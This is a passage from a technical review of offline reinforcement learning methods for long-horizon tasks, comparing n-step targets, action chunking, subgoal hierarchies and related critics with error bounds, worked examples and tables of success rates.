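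Four standard methods, among them IQL and an actor-critic method called SAC+BC that also imitates the data, levelled off far below full success. All four failed completely with eight cubes. The same methods generally did well with two cubes or a smaller puzzle on data from the same scripts, so poor data can't be the reason. The researchers then enlarged the networks 35-fold, to 591 million parameters. The larger networks did better on some tasks but mastered none, and they took eight days to train. Using ten critics instead of two made almost no difference, and making five times as many updates helped only in the maze.

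Changing the targets helped more. With n-step targets and the same network size, SAC+BC improved substantially on many of the tasks. It still failed with eight cubes, because the policy is also a bottleneck there. The best action for a distant goal can be a very complicated function of the state, so the policy can be hard to learn even with a perfect Q-function.

The researchers' method, SHARSA, shortens the horizon for both the critic and the policy. It uses best-of-N selection to choose a subgoal n steps ahead instead of an action, and its Q̂ learns from n-step targets. A policy trained to imitate the data then only has to reach that subgoal. SHARSA and a variant of it were the only methods with non-trivial success on all four tasks.

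Jeon and Lee later compared similar methods on these tasks and one more. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | One-step targets | n-step targets | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 3 | 78 | 42 |
| Puzzle with 20 buttons | 19 | 92 | 90 |
| Puzzle with 24 buttons | 13 | 53 | 55 |
| Four cubes | 20 | 21 | 74 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Most of the gain comes from longer targets in the maze and the puzzles, and from subgoals in the cube tasks. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a two-level hierarchy reduces the accumulation of errors but does not eliminate it, and that no method mastered all the tasks. They also acknowledge that SHARSA assumes the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal over short stretches.

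### What logged actions cost

That assumption matters because an n-step target for Q̂(s,a) includes the rewards from the actions that follow a in the data. If a better policy would have acted differently, the target is too low.

In the one-state example, let the data contain the good and bad actions equally often. Training with n-step targets then settles at

Q̂(good) = 50 + 0.5/(1−γ^n),

which is 100 for n = 1, 60.2 for n = 5 and 51.1 for n = 64. As n grows, the estimate approaches the value of the random policy that collected the data. The ranking survives here because both actions lead to the same place. Suppose instead that the agent first chooses between this state and a room that always pays 0.8 per step, which is worth 80. The one-state side is worth 100, but two-step targets already value it at 75, and the agent picks the wrong side.

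The same calculation gives a general bound. Let δ be the largest expected loss from one logged action, meaning V*(s) − Q*(s,a) averaged over the data's actions in a state. Each target then falls short by at most δ(γ + … + γ^(n−1)). Adding the fitting error and summing over rounds as before gives

value error ≤ ε/(1−γ^n) + δ × [1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ^n)].

The second term is zero for n = 1. Increasing n shrinks the first term and enlarges the second, and the total falls only if ε is larger than δ. Longer targets therefore help when a round of fitting adds more error than a typical logged action does. Choosing λ in advantage estimation involves a similar trade-off, but there the recorded actions come from the current policy.

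### What chunks cost

Action chunking removes this bias by training a chunked critic Q̂(s, a₁…a_h) to estimate the value of taking h actions in a row. Its target includes the sum of the h rewards that followed those actions. Because the whole sequence is an input, the rewards come from the same actions the critic is evaluating. The error factor is again 1/(1−γ^h).

However, the agent acts without feedback until the chunk ends. Suppose a light shows which of two buttons will give a reward of 1, and the rewarded button is chosen at random at each step. An agent that checks the light before every press has a value of 100. An agent that commits to five presses at a time sees the light only before the first press and guesses the other four, so its value is 60.2.

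Chunked targets can also be too high. If the log comes from an agent that watched the light, every recorded chunk earned the full reward, and the critic learns a value of 100 for sequences that are worth about 60 when executed without watching the light. Gireesh, Ju and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, write that chunking eliminates the bias of multi-step targets, and Jawaid calls its backups unbiased. Both claims hold if the environment is deterministic or the recorded actions didn't respond to chance events within the chunk. Chunks also enlarge the action space. For a humanoid with 21 joints, a chunk of five actions consists of 105 numbers.

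### Keeping the one-step target

Two methods from 2026 keep the one-step target and use longer segments to correct it. Chunk-Guided Q-Learning trains a chunked critic alongside a one-step critic and adds a penalty, with weight β, that pulls the one-step values towards the chunked ones. The agent acts with the one-step critic, so it can still react at every step.

Song and colleagues' analysis shows why β must be chosen carefully. At γ = 0.99, β = 0.01 halves the accumulated squared noise, but it can also move the estimate halfway from Q* to the chunked critic's value. The choice of β was also crucial in their experiments. The method scored highest on the three cube domains, but the one-step method did better on navigation. They suspect that chunked policies are hard to learn for walking robots and that the chunked critic is therefore a poor guide.

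Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, use logged segments only as bounds. Acting optimally after the first action can't be worse than following the recorded actions for a while and then acting optimally:

Q*(s_t,a_t) ≥ E[r_t + … + γ^(n−1) r_{t+n−1} + γ^n max over a′ of Q*(s_{t+n},a′)].

The learner adds a squared penalty only when Q̂ violates this inequality. In the one-state example with random data, a 64-step target computed from the true values averages 76.8, so an n-step learner would pull the correct estimate of 100 down towards 76.8. The penalty would not change that estimate. A similar inequality limits values from above, since a later action can't be worth more than acting optimally from an earlier state allows.

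Long-Horizon Q-Learning was tested on the giant humanoid maze, with training on fixed data and then on new experience. One-step targets solved none of the five tasks. n-step targets averaged 38.4% success at n = 4 but only 6.1% at n = 64, while Long-Horizon Q-Learning with 64-step segments reached 75.7%. All rewards were 0 or −1, so no true value could be positive, but the one-step learner's average estimate rose above zero in 14 of 15 runs and exceeded 900 in some. Long-Horizon Q-Learning's estimates stayed in the valid range. Across all the experiments, its penalties added 4.7% to the time per update.

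The method introduces an upward bias when outcomes are random, because a lucky segment raises the estimate but an unlucky one doesn't lower it. In tests that added random noise to the robots' actions, it still matched or beat one-step learning at every noise level.

### Varying the chunk and adding subgoals

A robot arm moving through open space can safely commit to many actions, but it needs feedback when it touches an object. Adaptive Q-Chunking therefore trains critics for several chunk lengths and picks a length in each state. When Gireesh and colleagues compared the raw Q-values, the agent always chose the shortest chunk. One likely reason is that shorter chunks leave the agent more freedom to adjust its actions, so their true values are at least as high. Gireesh and colleagues instead attribute the result to the discount, which multiplies the value at the end of a k-step chunk by γ^k.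 That seems less likely because an efficient chunk also brings the agent k steps closer to the reward, which raises the value at its end enough to offset the discount.

The method subtracts the typical value for each chunk length, which leaves an advantage, then divides this by γ^k and puts the results on a common scale. When no length is better than the others, the choice is close to random. On 25 manipulation tasks, the method's success rate was 62% after training on fixed data and 96% after further practice, compared with 52% and 86% for the best fixed-length method.

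Hierarchical Implicit Q-Chunking (Jawaid) combines chunks of k actions with subgoals c steps apart. Under the equal-error assumption, a task of T steps accumulates an error of at most (T/c + c/k)ε, and this bound is smallest at c = √(Tk). For T = 2,000 and k = 5, the smallest bound is 40ε, compared with 400ε for chunks alone, 89ε for subgoals alone and 2,000ε for one-step targets. On the giant humanoid maze, the method scored 33%, against 10% for the same kind of hierarchy without chunks. It did worse than another chunking method on a puzzle (1% against 16%). On a task with household objects, chunks longer than 10 steps lowered its score.

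### Learning short segments first

Jeon and Lee's method for goal-reaching tasks bootstraps from short segments to longer ones. It repeatedly splits a recorded segment in half until only single steps remain, learns the values of the shortest pieces first, and multiplies the values of two halves to get the target for the whole. A second loss with n-step targets connects segments from different recordings, since the best route may not appear in any single one.

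With n = 64, n-step learning needs a chain of 31 bootstrapped targets to cover a segment of 2,048 steps, while recursive halving needs only five levels. Both methods have the same worst-case error bound because the long value is still built from the same 32 pieces, but with halving, accurate short values reach the long ones in fewer stages. In a version of combination-lock with 2,048 states, the n-step learner misjudged long distances by 9.1 steps on average. The recursive method's error stayed low when it learned short segments before long ones, but was 9.14 steps without that order. In the giant maze, reversing the order reduced the success rate from 93% to 18%.

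The method requires deterministic dynamics, because the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. It also scored below SHARSA on the cube tasks, reaching 37% with four cubes and 5% with eight.

The next table collects average success rates in percent. Rows can't be compared with each other, because the tasks, data and training differ.

| Test | One-step targets | n-step targets | Fixed chunks | New method |
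|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, 30 manipulation tasks | 38 | 35 | 57 | 76 |
| Song and colleagues, 15 navigation tasks | 49 | 24 | 8 | 35 |
| Abraham and colleagues, giant humanoid maze | 0 | 38 (best n) | – | 76 |
| Gireesh and colleagues, 25 manipulation tasks | 58 | 57 | 86 | 96 |
| Jawaid, 9 mixed tasks | 13 | – | 2 | 53 |
| Jeon and Lee, 5 long tasks | 11 | 49 | – | 64 |

Fixed chunks helped in both sets of manipulation tasks and failed in navigation. In the giant humanoid maze, n-step targets reached 78% in one study and at most 38% in another. The first study may have done better because it had a billion transitions.

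### Choosing n

The bound above suggests comparing ε with δ, the average loss per logged action. By the performance difference lemma, δ is (1−γ) times the difference between the best policy's return and the average return of the data. If the data average 80, the best policy found so far has a return of 95 and γ = 0.99, δ is about 0.15. The average signed difference between Q̂ and its targets on held-out data, described earlier, gives a rough value for ε. If ε is 0.02, it is much smaller than δ, so the targets should be short. If the data come from near-experts and δ is 0.01, the targets can be long.

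The bound is only a starting point for choosing n. It always favours either the smallest or the largest n, but measured scores often peak in between because data quality and fitting error vary from state to state. A sensible procedure is to start at n = 5 and double it while the score improves.

Short tasks may not need fewer bootstrapping steps. On the smallest button puzzle, Song and colleagues report 100% for one-step targets and 63% for fixed chunks. On long tasks, the number of chained targets, T/n, indicates how much error accumulation remains.

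The critic's chunk length can differ from the number of actions the agent executes. For example, Decoupled Q-Chunking uses 25-step targets with chunks of five actions for manipulation, and its agent executes one action at a time in the humanoid mazes.

If n is too large, the score falls as n rises, and more data of the same kind doesn't help. The estimates also fall below the returns that the policy achieves. A tester can check for this underestimation without a simulator by freezing Q̂ and computing one-step targets from it. In the one-state example with n = 5, Q̂(good) is 60.2 and its one-step target is 60.6. Dividing the difference, 0.4, by 1−γ gives the shortfall of 40. Maximisation bias also raises one-step targets, so the difference is stronger evidence that n is too large if it grows with n.

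One can test whether action chunks are too long to execute in full by having the agent execute only the first action or two of each chunk and then choose again. If the score rises, the chunks are too long for the agent, though the same length may still work for training the critic.
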